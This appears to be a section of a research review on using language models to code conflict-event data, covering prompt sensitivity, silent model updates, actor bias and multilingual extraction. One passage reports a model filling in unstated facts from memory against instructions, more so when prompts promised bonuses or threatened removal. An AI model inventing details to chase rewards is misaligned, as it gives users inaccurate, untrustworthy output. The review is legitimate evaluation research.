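A better prompt often fails to stop a model from misapplying a rule. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to identify toxic online messages, then added definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts. These additions corrected only 34.8% of the models' original errors. Supplying wrong definitions did change the models' answers, but their reported confidence stayed about the same. A project that sends only low-confidence labels to a human reviewer could therefore miss errors caused by a mistaken definition.

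Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 equivalent prompts for sorting 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39% to 76%. GPT-4o mini did worst when asked what kind of answer someone would expect, and best when told to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer. Taking a majority vote across ten prompts made the results more stable and more accurate, but required running the model ten times on each question.

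Both models are small and old by late 2026, and the task was not conflict coding. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested newer models on political texts and found that techniques such as assigning the model a role made little difference once the coding rules were clear. Small changes to the prompt mainly affected how the models coded texts on which human coders also disagreed.

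No single prompt is likely to suit every model. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) compared six open models on four political coding tasks and found that the combination of model, prompt and other settings mattered more than any one choice. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, offer a general method for measuring how consistent a model's labels are when the prompt is reworded. Labels that stay consistent when the prompt changes may still depend on how the report is worded, since *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* found that loaded phrases can change a model's label.

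### When an update looks like an escalation

A project can keep its prompt fixed and still get different labels, because companies sometimes change the models they run online without telling users. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends recording the model's version and the exact prompt. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-3.5 on identical prompts and found that their ratings changed significantly, including for control items whose ratings should have stayed low. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* explains that routine fine-tuning can sharply change a model's behavior on some tasks without reducing its abilities.

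Updating a model could affect conflict data. Suppose a monitoring project codes 1,000 reports a month, and 200 of them describe violence against civilians. The company updates the model between March and April, while the level of violence stays the same.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled violence against civilians (of 200) | 160 | 180 |
| Wrongly labelled violence against civilians (of 800) | 40 | 64 |
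| Total recorded | 200 | 244 |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 91.6% |

The dataset shows a 22% rise in violence against civilians. The accuracy figure doesn't reveal the problem, because the updated model finds more of the real attacks but also raises more false alarms. An analyst might then find an explanation for the increase in April's news.

The project could detect a silent model update by coding the same set of old reports every month. If the count for March's reports rises from 200 to 244 when the model codes the same reports again in April, the model must have changed. A project can avoid silent updates by using an open model stored on its own computers. When a project switches models on purpose, it can run both on the same several months of reports and measure the difference before publishing new figures, or it can recode the older reports with the new model.

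### Human coders have habits too

Human coders also rely on more than the written rules. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a codebook for statements in which European politicians assign credit or blame for the results of EU summits. The original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The difference suggests that much of the original team's agreement came from unwritten conventions, which a model given the published codebook also lacks.

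Some apparent model errors come from the codebook or the human labels. When Tai and Li tested Llama 3.3 70B on BFRS, it correctly labelled only 42% of the events in the "other" category and labelled 30% as assassinations. The codebook defined "other" mainly by what it was not. It also let coders treat a body with bullet wounds as an assassination without evidence that anyone had singled out the victim. After Tai and Li clarified both entries, the F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535 on new reports. The changes also helped a different model, Gemma 4.

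The researchers left a third weak category alone because the human labels were inconsistent. BFRS's coders had classified some reports of security forces destroying the homes or hideouts of suspected militants as attacks on civilians, and other, nearly identical reports as attacks on combatants. A model applying one rule could not match both labels.

Nakamura and colleagues argue that researchers should stop assuming the human is right whenever a person and a model disagree. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave 13 models and three human coders the same codebooks, with no training or discussion. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed with each other more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha of between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the human coders' alpha was 0.28, and the same models'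 alphas with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

In one study, researchers rewrote an unclear codebook, and agreement among the human coders (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models came close to that level, though two small models did worse with the longer instructions. This is good evidence that vague rules cause much of the disagreement blamed on models.

The study is weaker evidence that models code as well as a professional conflict-data team. The three human coders were the researchers, all doctoral students, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. They also used GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, to help draft the codebooks. People and models can agree because both use the ordinary meaning of a word and ignore the same exception in the codebook.

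*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) argues that a human coder who finds a concept unclear will ask what it means, while a model that simply returns a label may accept the concept and produce plausible labels. The paper's simulations show that neither a more accurate model nor statistical correction afterwards can fix the resulting bias on its own.

### What a fair comparison would require

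In a fair comparison, people and models would work from the same reports and written rules. If the human coders also get training and feedback, the models should get any coding decisions made during it. Several trained coders should take part so that researchers can compare the models with the normal range of human disagreement. Experts would then judge the answers against the written rules, without seeing the labels already in the dataset.

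Human coders should also take the tests that change the codebook. None of the three studies that rearranged codebooks did this. A person told that AID now means a threat would probably make mistakes too, so a model's low score on swapped labels is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with.

Testing a realistic rule change would be more informative. Suppose a codebook treats an attack on a village as a battle if village guards fire back, and the project decides to count it as violence against civilians instead. Researchers could take 100 reports in which guards fired back and 100 in which nobody did, and have people and models code all 200 under the old rule and then the new one. Only the labels for the first 100 should change. The other 100 serve as a control, because models can change many labels even when the rules stay the same. If a model changed 60 labels where guards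 fired back and 20 where nobody did, some of the 60 changes would probably be noise. The three studies that rearranged codebooks tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters, so researchers would need to run this test on the best models of late 2026 before anyone could say whether they follow a codebook more closely than trained people do.

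## Bias between state and non-state actors

If a model misses killings by soldiers more often than killings by rebels, its records will make the government look less violent than it is, and its overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) looked for this bias using 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, two countries where government forces are fighting Boko Haram and several other armed groups.

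Each model assigned an event one of ACLED's six event types, based on ACLED's short description of the event. Four small open models did this zero-shot, with a prompt that named the six types but did not define them: Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). The study compared them with AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, which were fine-tuned on ACLED's records.

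The fine-tuned models were far more accurate than the zero-shot models. AfroConfliLLAMA matched ACLED's event type for 97% of the Nigerian events. The zero-shot models matched it for 75% to 87% of events in Nigeria and 58% to 70% in Cameroon.

### Battles coded as attacks on civilians

Muki and Owolabi paid most attention to two opposite errors. "False legitimation" means coding an attack on civilians as a battle, and "false illegitimation" means coding a battle as an attack on civilians:

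false legitimation rate = attacks on civilians coded as battles ÷ all attacks on civilians

false illegitimation rate = battles coded as attacks on civilians ÷ all battles

The names of these errors are too strong, because ACLED's "battle" category does not imply that the violence was lawful and also includes insurgent ambushes of soldiers. The errors still matter because they determine whether a dataset records the dead as victims of an attack on civilians or as casualties of a fight.

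| Model | Nigeria: attacks coded as battles (of 273) | Nigeria: battles coded as attacks (of 409) | Cameroon: attacks coded as battles (of 362) | Cameroon: battles coded as attacks (of 339) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0 | 46 | 0 | 62 |
| Llama | 0 | 25 | 0 | 35 |
| Mistral | 3 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| OLMo | 2 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Gemma coded 18.3% of Cameroon's battles as violence against civilians and never made the reverse error. This mistake alone would raise recorded attacks on civilians by 17%, from 362 to 424. Gemma used the label even when both sides were clearly armed, as when a militia killed 12 security personnel at their base, and also applied it to a curfew. It may have used "violence against civilians" as a general label for trouble, which is easier to do when the prompt gives no definitions.

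Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help. With three examples of each event type, the number of battles in Cameroon that Gemma coded as attacks on civilians fell from 62 to 22, but it also coded nine attacks on civilians as battles. With five examples, it made 34 errors of the first kind and seven of the second. Llama's errors became almost even, at 12 and 13. The number of battles that Mistral coded as attacks rose from 16 to 32 with three examples and 36 with five, while OLMo's fell from 14 to 11 and then rose to 38.

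The models rarely coded an attack on civilians as a battle, but Mistral did so six times in Cameroon. Four of the six cases appear in the study's list of events on which the models disagreed most. State forces carried out three of those four attacks. In one, soldiers killed a man they had mistaken for a separatist, and in another they killed three former separatists. A model that relies on the word "separatist" will code both as clashes between armed groups. Four cases are too few to establish a bias towards the state, but they illustrate how one could arise.

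### Gaps between state and non-state actors

To compare the two kinds of actor directly, the study used three measures from research on algorithmic fairness. Here V stands for violence against civilians, and each measure subtracts the figure for non-state actors from the figure for state actors:

parity difference = P(model codes V | state) − P(model codes V | non-state)

recall gap = P(model codes V | ACLED codes V, state) − P(model codes V | ACLED codes V, non-state)

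false positive gap = P(model codes V | ACLED codes another type, state) − P(model codes V | ACLED codes another type, non-state)

Unlike the first measure, the other two use ACLED's labels, so they can separate a model's mistakes from real differences in what armies and armed groups do. The table gives all three in percentage points.

| Model | Nigeria: parity | Nigeria: recall | Nigeria: false positives | Cameroon: parity | Cameroon: recall | Cameroon: false positives |
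|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −18.2 | −1.2 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −0.7 | +2.9 |
| Llama | −36.4 | 0.0 | −17.7 | −11.2 | −3.3 | −4.8 |
| Mistral | −32.3 | −22.5 | −5.3 | −16.4 | +2.9 | −14.5 |
| OLMo | −32.7 | −12.5 | −7.3 | −10.2 | +8.9 | −8.3 |
| AfroConfliBERT | −30.7 | −4.0 | −0.6 | −5.8 | −1.0 | +8.4 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −31.7 | −6.6 | −0.8 | −11.6 | −3.8 | +1.3 |

(An appendix to the study defines the measures with "battle" as the label of interest, which would reverse their meaning. The results can't have come from that definition. Llama never coded an attack on civilians as a battle in Nigeria, so its false positive gap there would have been exactly zero.)

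The most worrying result is from Nigeria, where Mistral's recall for ACLED-recorded attacks on civilians was 22.5 percentage points lower when the perpetrator was a state force than when it was a non-state actor. OLMo had a smaller gap in the same direction. In Cameroon, though, both models were slightly better at recognising attacks by the state, so neither model was consistently biased in one direction.

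False positives were more consistent. Llama, Mistral and OLMo wrongly coded V more often for non-state actors in both countries, although Llama's gap in Cameroon could be due to chance. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT instead wrongly coded V 8.4 points more often for state forces.

Mistral coded only three of the 273 attacks on civilians in Nigeria as battles. Those three could explain the whole gap only if state forces had carried out 13 or fewer of the attacks (3 ÷ 0.225). Mistral probably coded some of the other attacks it missed as protests. Mistral and Llama both coded a protest when a soldier fired at a crowd during local elections and killed a girl. Mistral, Llama and OLMo all coded a protest when police attacked a journalist while enforcing a curfew.

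The models' errors may have depended more on the setting of the violence than on who committed it. All three also chose "protest" when unidentified gunmen fired shots to enforce a stay-at-home order. If soldiers and police attack civilians around crowds and curfews more often than non-state groups do, a model that overuses "protest" will miss more state violence even if the perpetrator's identity has no effect on its coding.

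### How much of the gap is in ACLED's own labels

Muki and Owolabi interpret the parity differences as evidence that models favour state actors "in identical tactical contexts". The measure can't show this, because it compares all state events with all non-state events. Suppose 100 of 500 events involving state forces are attacks on civilians, compared with 250 of 500 events involving armed groups. A model that classified every event correctly would have a parity difference of 20% − 50%, or −30 percentage points.

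ACLED's categories make a gap of this kind likely. If soldiers shoot peaceful protesters, ACLED codes the event as a protest with excessive force. It codes an air strike on a village as remote violence, and arrests as strategic developments. But it codes abductions, a common tactic of armed groups in both countries, as violence against civilians (V). Much of the harm states do to civilians therefore does not get the V label, even when ACLED has recorded it correctly.

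A clash between the army and rebels involves both state and non-state actors, but the study's lists show a single actor for each event. If the study grouped events by the actor in ACLED's first column, many of these clashes would count as state events only because ACLED listed the army first.

AfroConfliLLAMA's results for Nigeria show how large the gap in ACLED's labels must be. The model had a parity difference of −0.317 and misclassified 3% of events. Each error can add or remove at most one V. If the model's error rate is *e*ₛ on state events and *e*ₙ on non-state events, the share of events it codes as V therefore differs from ACLED's share by at most *e*ₛ for state events and *e*ₙ for non-state events. The model's gap between the two groups can then differ from ACLED's gap by at most *e*ₛ + *e*ₙ.

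If the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is the average of the two, so *e*ₛ + *e*ₙ = 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. The gap in ACLED's own labels is then at least:

0.317 − 0.06 = 0.257

The bound is weaker when the groups differ in size. If state forces accounted for only 20% of the events, all the errors could be in those events, which would give that group an error rate of 0.03 ÷ 0.2 = 0.15. ACLED's gap would then be at least 0.167.

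The recall and false positive gaps give a bound that holds for groups of any size. Let *s* and *n* be the shares of state and non-state events that ACLED codes as V, and let *R* and *F* be the model's recall and false positive rate for non-state events. Then:

parity difference = *s* × recall gap + (1 − *s*) × false positive gap + (*s* − *n*) × (*R* − *F*)

The first two terms come from the model treating the groups differently. Their sum is a weighted average of −0.066 and −0.008, so unequal treatment accounts for at most 0.066 of AfroConfliLLAMA's 0.317 parity difference, or about a fifth. The last term must therefore be at least 0.251. Because *R* − *F* cannot exceed 1, ACLED's shares must also differ by at least 0.251. The same calculation with AfroConfliBERT's results shows that ACLED's shares differ by at least 0.267.

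This changes which model looks fairest. Gemma has the smallest parity difference in Nigeria, −18.2 points, but a model that reproduced ACLED's labels perfectly would have a difference of at least −26.7 points. Gemma's difference is smaller partly because it codes so many other events as violence against civilians. A model trained to have a parity difference of zero would have to make errors.

The recall and false positive gaps avoid the base-rate problem, but they still compare different events. In Cameroon, all four zero-shot models coded V when militants looted two houses and when an unidentified armed group looted food, clothes and a bicycle. When soldiers looted a village and fired in the air, only Gemma coded V, and the other three chose "riot". ACLED codes all three events as strategic developments. The contrast may reflect actor bias, but the reports differ in other ways, and the models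 were less consistent when militants looted in Nigeria.

None of the three measures can detect a bias that the model shares with ACLED, such as coding the dead as fighters because an army said they were.

### Summaries and possible overlap

The study gave the models ACLED's summaries instead of the original reports. Like the GTD summaries in the ConfliBERT test, these are tidier than news reports and often contain strong hints about the label, such as "clashed with" for a battle. A news article might give the army's version in the first paragraph and a villager's in the tenth. The study therefore can't show how the models would handle conflicting accounts, where bias towards official ones could matter most.

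Using summaries especially helps the fine-tuned models, because they learned from the same organisation's writing as well as its labels. Muki and Owolabi closely examined 20 Cameroonian events and found that the part of the text that most influenced AfroConfliBERT's answer was a verb such as "killed" or "ambushed" in 60% of cases and a punctuation mark in the other 40%. They suggest that the model may partly have memorised sentence patterns.

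Overlap between training and test events could also raise the fine-tuned models' scores. ACLED splits a five-day battle into five events whose summaries may be almost identical, so removing events with the same ID number does not remove all the overlap. If four of those events are in the training data and the fifth is in the test, the model may be tested on nearly the same summary and label it was trained on. The events in the study's lists run from 2020 to 2024, so researchers could train only on the earlier years and test on the later ones, or keep every event from the same episode on one side of the split. They could also search for test summaries that closely resemble training summaries and report accuracy without them.

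Overlap would affect the bias results as well as the accuracy. A model that has memorised ACLED's labels will have small gaps in recall and false positives on familiar events, but it might still treat soldiers and rebels differently in a new conflict.

### Which wording should change a label

The study also changed words in the summaries to see whether the models' labels changed. A changed label can be correct, because some words add facts that ACLED's rules depend on.

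| Original | New version | Should ACLED's label change? |
|---|---|---|
| Militants shot a motorcyclist | Militants brutally shot a motorcyclist | No, brutality is not part of any definition |
| Soldiers detained six traders | Soldiers arrested six traders | No, the act is the same |
| Soldiers killed four villagers | Soldiers killed four militants in an exchange of fire | Yes, to a battle |
| Soldiers shot at traders | Soldiers shot at peaceful protesters | Yes, to a protest |
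| Soldiers arrested six traders | Militants abducted six traders | Yes, to violence against civilians |

Changing the actor can matter even more in other datasets. The GTD excludes attacks by states, so replacing militants with soldiers should remove an attack from it. BFRS, the dataset on Pakistan, has a separate category for government attacks on civilians. A coder who ignored the actor would therefore code state attacks incorrectly in both datasets.

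Some of the study's changes are hard to judge by this standard. Replacing a verb with "engaged" changed three of six labels in Cameroon, but the word suggests that both sides were fighting, so a switch to "battle" might be correct. "Unprovoked" could be useful evidence if the original didn't make clear who was armed, but it adds nothing to a report that gunmen killed a passing motorcyclist.

The phrase "violating human rights" changed labels at the highest rate in the study, 66.7% in Cameroon (95% confidence interval 22% to 96%). That is four cases out of six, apparently one event coded by each of the six models, and one event can't show how often the phrase misleads models. The phrase expresses a judgement and doesn't add facts about who was armed, so it should not normally change a label, though a careful coder might check whether soldiers had shot prisoners.

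Better evidence comes from Nigeria, where the study tested two added phrases in 114 cases each, apparently 19 events coded by six models. Adding "unprovoked" changed the label in 21.1% of cases, and adding "using excessive force" changed it in 19.3%. Neutral edits, such as replacing "said" with "stated" or "Monday" with "Tuesday", changed only 4.4%. In Cameroon, the two phrases changed labels little more often than neutral edits did, and neutral edits changed 12.2% of labels.

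The general models were more sensitive than the fine-tuned ones. In Nigeria, condemning phrases changed 34.2% of OLMo's labels and 26.3% of Mistral's, compared with 10.5% for AfroConfliLLAMA and 7.9% for AfroConfliBERT. These figures count every change, including any that corrected a mistake. They also come from only 19 events, and because all six models labeled the same events, the 114 tests are not independent. The results suggest only that loaded language can change the labels of small models when they have no definitions to work from.

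Asking a model to explain its label would not reliably expose the problem. When Llama changed its label for an event in Cameroon, it also changed its stated reasons 97.7% of the time, but it mentioned the inserted words in only 18.2% of cases, and Mistral mentioned them in 8.3%. A reviewer would usually find a plausible account of the event and no sign that a loaded phrase had changed the label.

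Confidence scores helped somewhat in finding errors, but they helped less with Llama, the most accurate general model in Nigeria. When Llama coded only the 84% of events on which its confidence was at least 0.9, its accuracy rose from 86.5% to 88.8%. In Cameroon, Mistral could exceed 80% accuracy only if people coded 47% of the events.

### Evidence from other models and conflicts

Tai and Li's work on BFRS offers a partial check with a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In their first sample of reports, the model found only 46% of the events that human coders had classed as government attacks on civilians, though 85% of the events it put in that category matched the human coding. The low recall resembles Mistral's missed state attacks in Nigeria. But the human coders labelled this category inconsistently, which limits the recall any model could achieve. There is also no matching figure for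 armed groups committing the same acts, so the result can't establish an actor bias.

Swapping the actors in otherwise identical texts isolates bias better. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) did this with countries instead of state and non-state actors. It used 61 scenarios describing violations of international law and reversed which country was the aggressor. Seven open models then classified the violation, rated its severity, or argued for one side. The models included Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B, which are newer and mostly much larger than those in the West African study.

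Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the differences between the two answers from 0 to 15. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional countries or countries without a recent conflict. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. The fictional countries are a useful control because a model has no history to associate with them. The researchers also reworded the prompt slightly without changing the country. Swapping countries in conflict or tension produced 1.24 points more inconsistency than rewording alone.

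Part of the difference came from models rejecting the scenario for only one of the two countries. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension, and its score fell from 4.96 to 3.27 when the researchers excluded pairs with such rejections. If an event-coding model dismisses a report of an attack by one army as implausible but accepts the same report about another army, the first attack may never enter the dataset. But the scenarios were hypothetical and set in the future, and the tasks called for long legal arguments, so the effect may be much larger or smaller when a model codes news reports.

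Older studies also found geopolitical bias. *BIPOLAR* (2025) found that every model it tested, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, expressed more favourable sentiment towards Ukraine than towards Russia, for both positive and negative events. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models competing national accounts of historical events involving the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The models favoured some countries' accounts, and simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect. Both studies measure attitudes or preferences between narratives, and a model that expresses negative sentiment towards an army could still code its battles correctly.

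Loaded wording also affects some closed commercial models. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked models about political issues and found that loaded terms moved the answers of all seven open models towards the position they implied. Questions with loaded premises had a similar effect on three closed models, although the effect on Gemini's multiple-choice answers was no longer significant after allowing for similarities within each topic. These were questions of opinion, whereas a model coding events has a codebook, which gives it firmer grounds for ignoring the wording.

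Tests of newer models suggest that details missing from an article may be a bigger problem than details it states. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna short texts about people who shared the names of 995 public figures. When a text described a famous actor's namesake as a plumber, all three models followed the text. When a text gave no occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the famous person's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for invented names, despite instructions to use only the text. The other two models did not fill such gaps from memory.

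A model might make the same mistake about an armed group with a reputation for massacres. If a report states that the group killed six people but not whether they were civilians, the model might assume that they were, yet assume that six people killed by an army were fighters. Coders need that missing fact to distinguish a battle from an attack on civilians. The risk of this mistake is inferred from a test on celebrities, in a study that did not involve coding violence.

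GPT-5.6 Luna also filled in more gaps when the prompt promised a bonus for specific answers or threatened to remove inaccurate coders. Replacing the names with a neutral marker stopped it from doing so. A conflict project could hide the names of armed groups in the same way and compare the labels with and without them. It would have to keep each actor's type, because ACLED's rules treat an arrest by police differently from an abduction by militants. Hiding names can therefore reduce bias against a particular group, but not bias between states and non-state groups.

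The studies all found that identities and loaded wording can influence language models, but they found no consistent direction, and none tested how current commercial models code matched conflict reports. A direct test would use two versions of each report, one with soldiers and one with rebels, in which armed men kill people who are clearly unarmed civilians. Both versions should receive the ACLED label of violence against civilians, so differences in base rates could not affect the result.

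Suppose a model coded 200 such pairs.

| | Soldiers: coded V | Soldiers: coded otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels: coded V | 170 | 20 |
| Rebels: coded otherwise | 4 | 6 |

The model would recognise 190 of the rebel attacks and 174 of the state attacks, so its recall would be 8 points lower for state attacks. The label would differ within 24 pairs, and rewording each report without changing the perpetrator would show how many of those differences to expect from ordinary instability. Matched reports of battles would show whether the model also miscodes battles as attacks on civilians, since a model that coded every killing that way could pass the first test.

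## Languages and local armed groups

Reports of political violence often appear first in a local language, and some appear only in that language. Language can affect conflict data in three ways. A project may not collect reports in some languages. A model may read some languages less accurately than English. When someone asks a model about an attack without supplying a report, the answer may depend on the language of the question. A better model can reduce reading errors, but it can't code reports that the project didn't collect, such as a Hausa radio bulletin.

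### Which languages each dataset collects

ACLED hires researchers who know a region's languages and gives priority to local sources. For each event, it records how close its sources were to it, on a scale from local partners to international media. A Mogadishu newspaper counts as subnational for an attack in Mogadishu, while Reuters counts as international for an attack in Nigeria. Users can check whether a district's records depend on distant news agencies.

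Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *LEMONADE* that the ACLED researcher who codes an event also writes an English summary of it. A second researcher who knows the region checks the record. A regional manager and a central team then review it, but they rely mainly on the English summary, so they are unlikely to catch a word that the coder misread.

UCDP's general search uses English words, but the results include local news that BBC Monitoring, a media-tracking service, has translated. Högbladh also lists separate searches in Spanish for Colombia, Mexico and Guatemala, in Portuguese for Angola, and in Russian for Russia and Ukraine. The search words also vary with the type of violence, and those for Mexico include the Spanish for "dismember" and "behead".

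Coverage is thinner for some other languages. The Nigerian newspapers on UCDP's list, such as *Punch* and *Vanguard*, publish mainly in English. An attack reported only in Hausa would have to reach UCDP through BBC Monitoring, a research group or one of the social media accounts that its coders follow. Högbladh cites the restructuring of BBC Monitoring in the early 2010s as one reason the amount of reporting varies between periods. If BBC Monitoring translates fewer bulletins from a region, recorded violence there may fall even when actual violence does not, unless UCDP's coders find other sources.

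Machine-coded datasets depend more heavily on what their news feeds contain. POLECAT takes in news in English and in six other languages, which software translates into English. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes GDELT as drawing mainly on English-language sources and largely lacking reports in Bambara, Hausa, Tigrinya and Burmese. This description comes from researchers who used GDELT, not from GDELT itself. If it is right, GDELT has gaps in its coverage of parts of Mali, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Myanmar, which have all had recent wars.

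### Reading news in 20 languages

Semnani and colleagues built a dataset called LEMONADE to test how well models read different languages. They started with 344,116 events that ACLED recorded between January 2024 and January 2025, and used the online articles behind them. The dataset has 39,786 events in 171 countries, each with one article in one of 20 languages. A model has to choose among 25 event types, fill in details such as the location, deaths and crowd size, and match the people and groups involved to a list of 10,707 actors.

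Hausa, Amharic and Swahili are not among the 20 languages. The researchers kept only languages with at least 500 events and left out all social media posts, because many relied on images. They also dropped the shortest 1% of documents, which often came from ACLED's local partners. These choices make the test cleaner, but the test can't show how well a model reads Hausa reports from northern Nigeria or Amharic reports from Ethiopia.

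The best zero-shot system, which used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, had an F1 of 58.3% for the whole task. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, reached 78.4% after the researchers fine-tuned it on articles about events from January to March 2024. The test used events from the following ten months. If a system chose the wrong event type, all its other answers for that article counted as wrong.

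Semnani and colleagues give only an overall score and an English score for the whole task. GPT-4o scored 55.9% in English. The table shows F1 for each step in each language, rounded to the nearest percentage point. The second column shows the event-type score a program would get by always choosing the most common type in that language.

| Language | Type: always the most common | Type: GPT-4o | Other details: GPT-4o | Actors: GPT-4o | Actors: Aya, fine-tuned |
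|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 16 | 74 | 73 | 46 | 81 |
| Burmese | 19 | 71 | 71 | 45 | 70 |
| Russian | 23 | 77 | 83 | 42 | 82 |
| French | 30 | 73 | 85 | 52 | 74 |
| English | 31 | 72 | 85 | 50 | 80 |
| Spanish | 33 | 76 | 91 | 47 | 81 |
| Hebrew | 40 | 76 | 64 | 33 | 83 |
| Ukrainian | 40 | 76 | 74 | 51 | 89 |
| Portuguese | 43 | 74 | 91 | 50 | 87 |
| Somali | 49 | 80 | 72 | 55 | 61 |
| Persian | 63 | 84 | 84 | 56 | 85 |
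| Turkish | 66 | 85 | 89 | 44 | 88 |
| Nepali | 77 | 77 | 88 | 46 | 86 |
| Dutch | 82 | 90 | 92 | 53 | 85 |
| Indonesian | 86 | 78 | 93 | 45 | 91 |
| German | 86 | 89 | 91 | 42 | 82 |
| Chinese | 89 | 85 | 89 | 55 | 91 |
| Italian | 92 | 89 | 94 | 45 | 86 |
| Japanese | 99 | 86 | 94 | 22 | 81 |
| Korean | 99 | 86 | 90 | 38 | 89 |
| All | 50 | 80 | 85 | 46 | 83 |

GPT-4o's high scores for event type in Korean and Japanese are weak evidence of how well it reads those languages. Nearly all the articles were about peaceful protests, so a program could score 99% in Korean by guessing "peaceful protest" every time. GPT-4o did worse than this kind of guessing in five languages.

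Arabic, Burmese, Russian, French, English and Spanish allow a fairer comparison because no single event type dominates their articles. GPT-4o's scores for event type in these languages ranged only from 71% to 77%, and Burmese was less than a point behind English. Weaker models had much larger gaps between languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55% in English, 38% in Burmese and 24% in Somali.

Even GPT-4o did worse on other details in some languages, scoring 85% in English but 73% in Arabic, 71% in Burmese and 64% in Hebrew. Part of this gap is probably because GPT-4o reads those languages less well. Differences in the mix of events may also contribute, since reports of air strikes and reports of marches call for different details.

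Fine-tuning did not always help. The fine-tuned Aya model was better than GPT-4o at choosing event types overall (87.5% against 79.6%), but worse in Burmese (66% against 71%) and Somali (71% against 80%), two languages missing from Aya's original training. A project that covers Somalia or Myanmar therefore can't rely on average scores to choose a model.

The average also depends heavily on protests, because peaceful protests make up 46% of the events in LEMONADE, while armed clashes and direct attacks make up about 9% each. A system could score well overall and still perform poorly on the events that matter most for conflict warning.

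ACLED's coders use maps, images and field reports as well as articles, so the place in a record often does not appear in the article that a model reads. Semnani and colleagues therefore replaced ACLED's locations with the most specific place that each article supported. A language model did most of this work, and the researchers judged 97% of the locations they checked to be correct. In one example, an article reported an attack in Mand, in Pakistan's Kech district, while ACLED's record gave Bolan Mach, in Kachhi district. The article and the record may have described different attacks.

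Replacing the locations makes the test a fairer measure of models, but also easier than the coding ACLED does. If an article names only a district, the test counts the district as fully correct, although a human coder might find the village in another source.

### Matching a report to an armed group

Matching actors to the list was the weakest step for GPT-4o. It scored 45.7% with ZEST, a method Semnani and colleagues designed for this purpose. The model first writes short descriptions of who seems to be involved, and a search program finds actors on the list with similar descriptions. The model then discards candidates that the article does not support and gives the others a role, such as attacker or victim. An earlier method called OneNet, which matches names found in the text, scored 23.7% with the same model.

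An actor's name on the list may differ from the name used in the article. One article reported that the Taliban had broken up a rally in Kabul by retired civil servants and soldiers. Because the Taliban now govern the country, the list has no separate entry for them in this role, and the correct answer is "Military Forces of Afghanistan". Before they took power in 2021, a coder would have recorded them as rebels. The retired soldiers belong under "Former Military Forces of Afghanistan", which both versions of OneNet missed. In the article about Mand, the armed group's spokesman called its fighters "Sarmachars", a word that few readers outside Balochistan would know.

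New groups are even harder, because a model's training data contains little or nothing about them. In LEMONADE, 44.3% of the actors in the validation and test articles did not appear in the training articles. The table compares F1 for these actors with F1 for the rest.

| System | Actors in the training articles | New actors |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, fine-tuned | 84.5% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o with ZEST | 48.9% | 20.0% |
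| GPT-4o with OneNet | 23.2% | 30.4% |

Aya generates an actor's name from what it learned in training instead of searching the list, so it rarely produces a name it has not seen before. It still scores 82.7% overall because most mentions are of familiar actors, such as police forces and protesters. OneNet did best on new actors, perhaps because it starts from names in the text. Fine-tuned models had a similar weakness in tests on UCDP's records.

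Even these low scores may overstate accuracy in practice, because every actor in LEMONADE already had an entry on the list, with a description that GPT-4o had written from articles about that actor. A newly announced militia has no entry, so a system that must choose from the list will pick the wrong group or a general label until someone notices the mistake and adds the new name.

Groups also split, merge and change their names, and reports in Arabic, French and English may spell the same name in three ways. Suppose fighting between a new group and an army kills 30 people in one year. If a model treats two spellings as two groups, one with 18 deaths and the other with 12, neither conflict reaches UCDP's threshold of 25 deaths. Unless deaths in another year reach the threshold, all 30 would be missing from the dataset.

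Human coders make similar errors, though less often. When ACLED's quality team checked 1,265 randomly selected events, it found missing actors in 32, wrong locations in 12 and wrong event types in five. ACLED's coders work from a list of actors that they keep up to date, and they discuss difficult cases. A model that codes one article at a time can do neither unless the project gives it the current list and a way to flag names that are not on it.

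### Asking about airstrikes from memory

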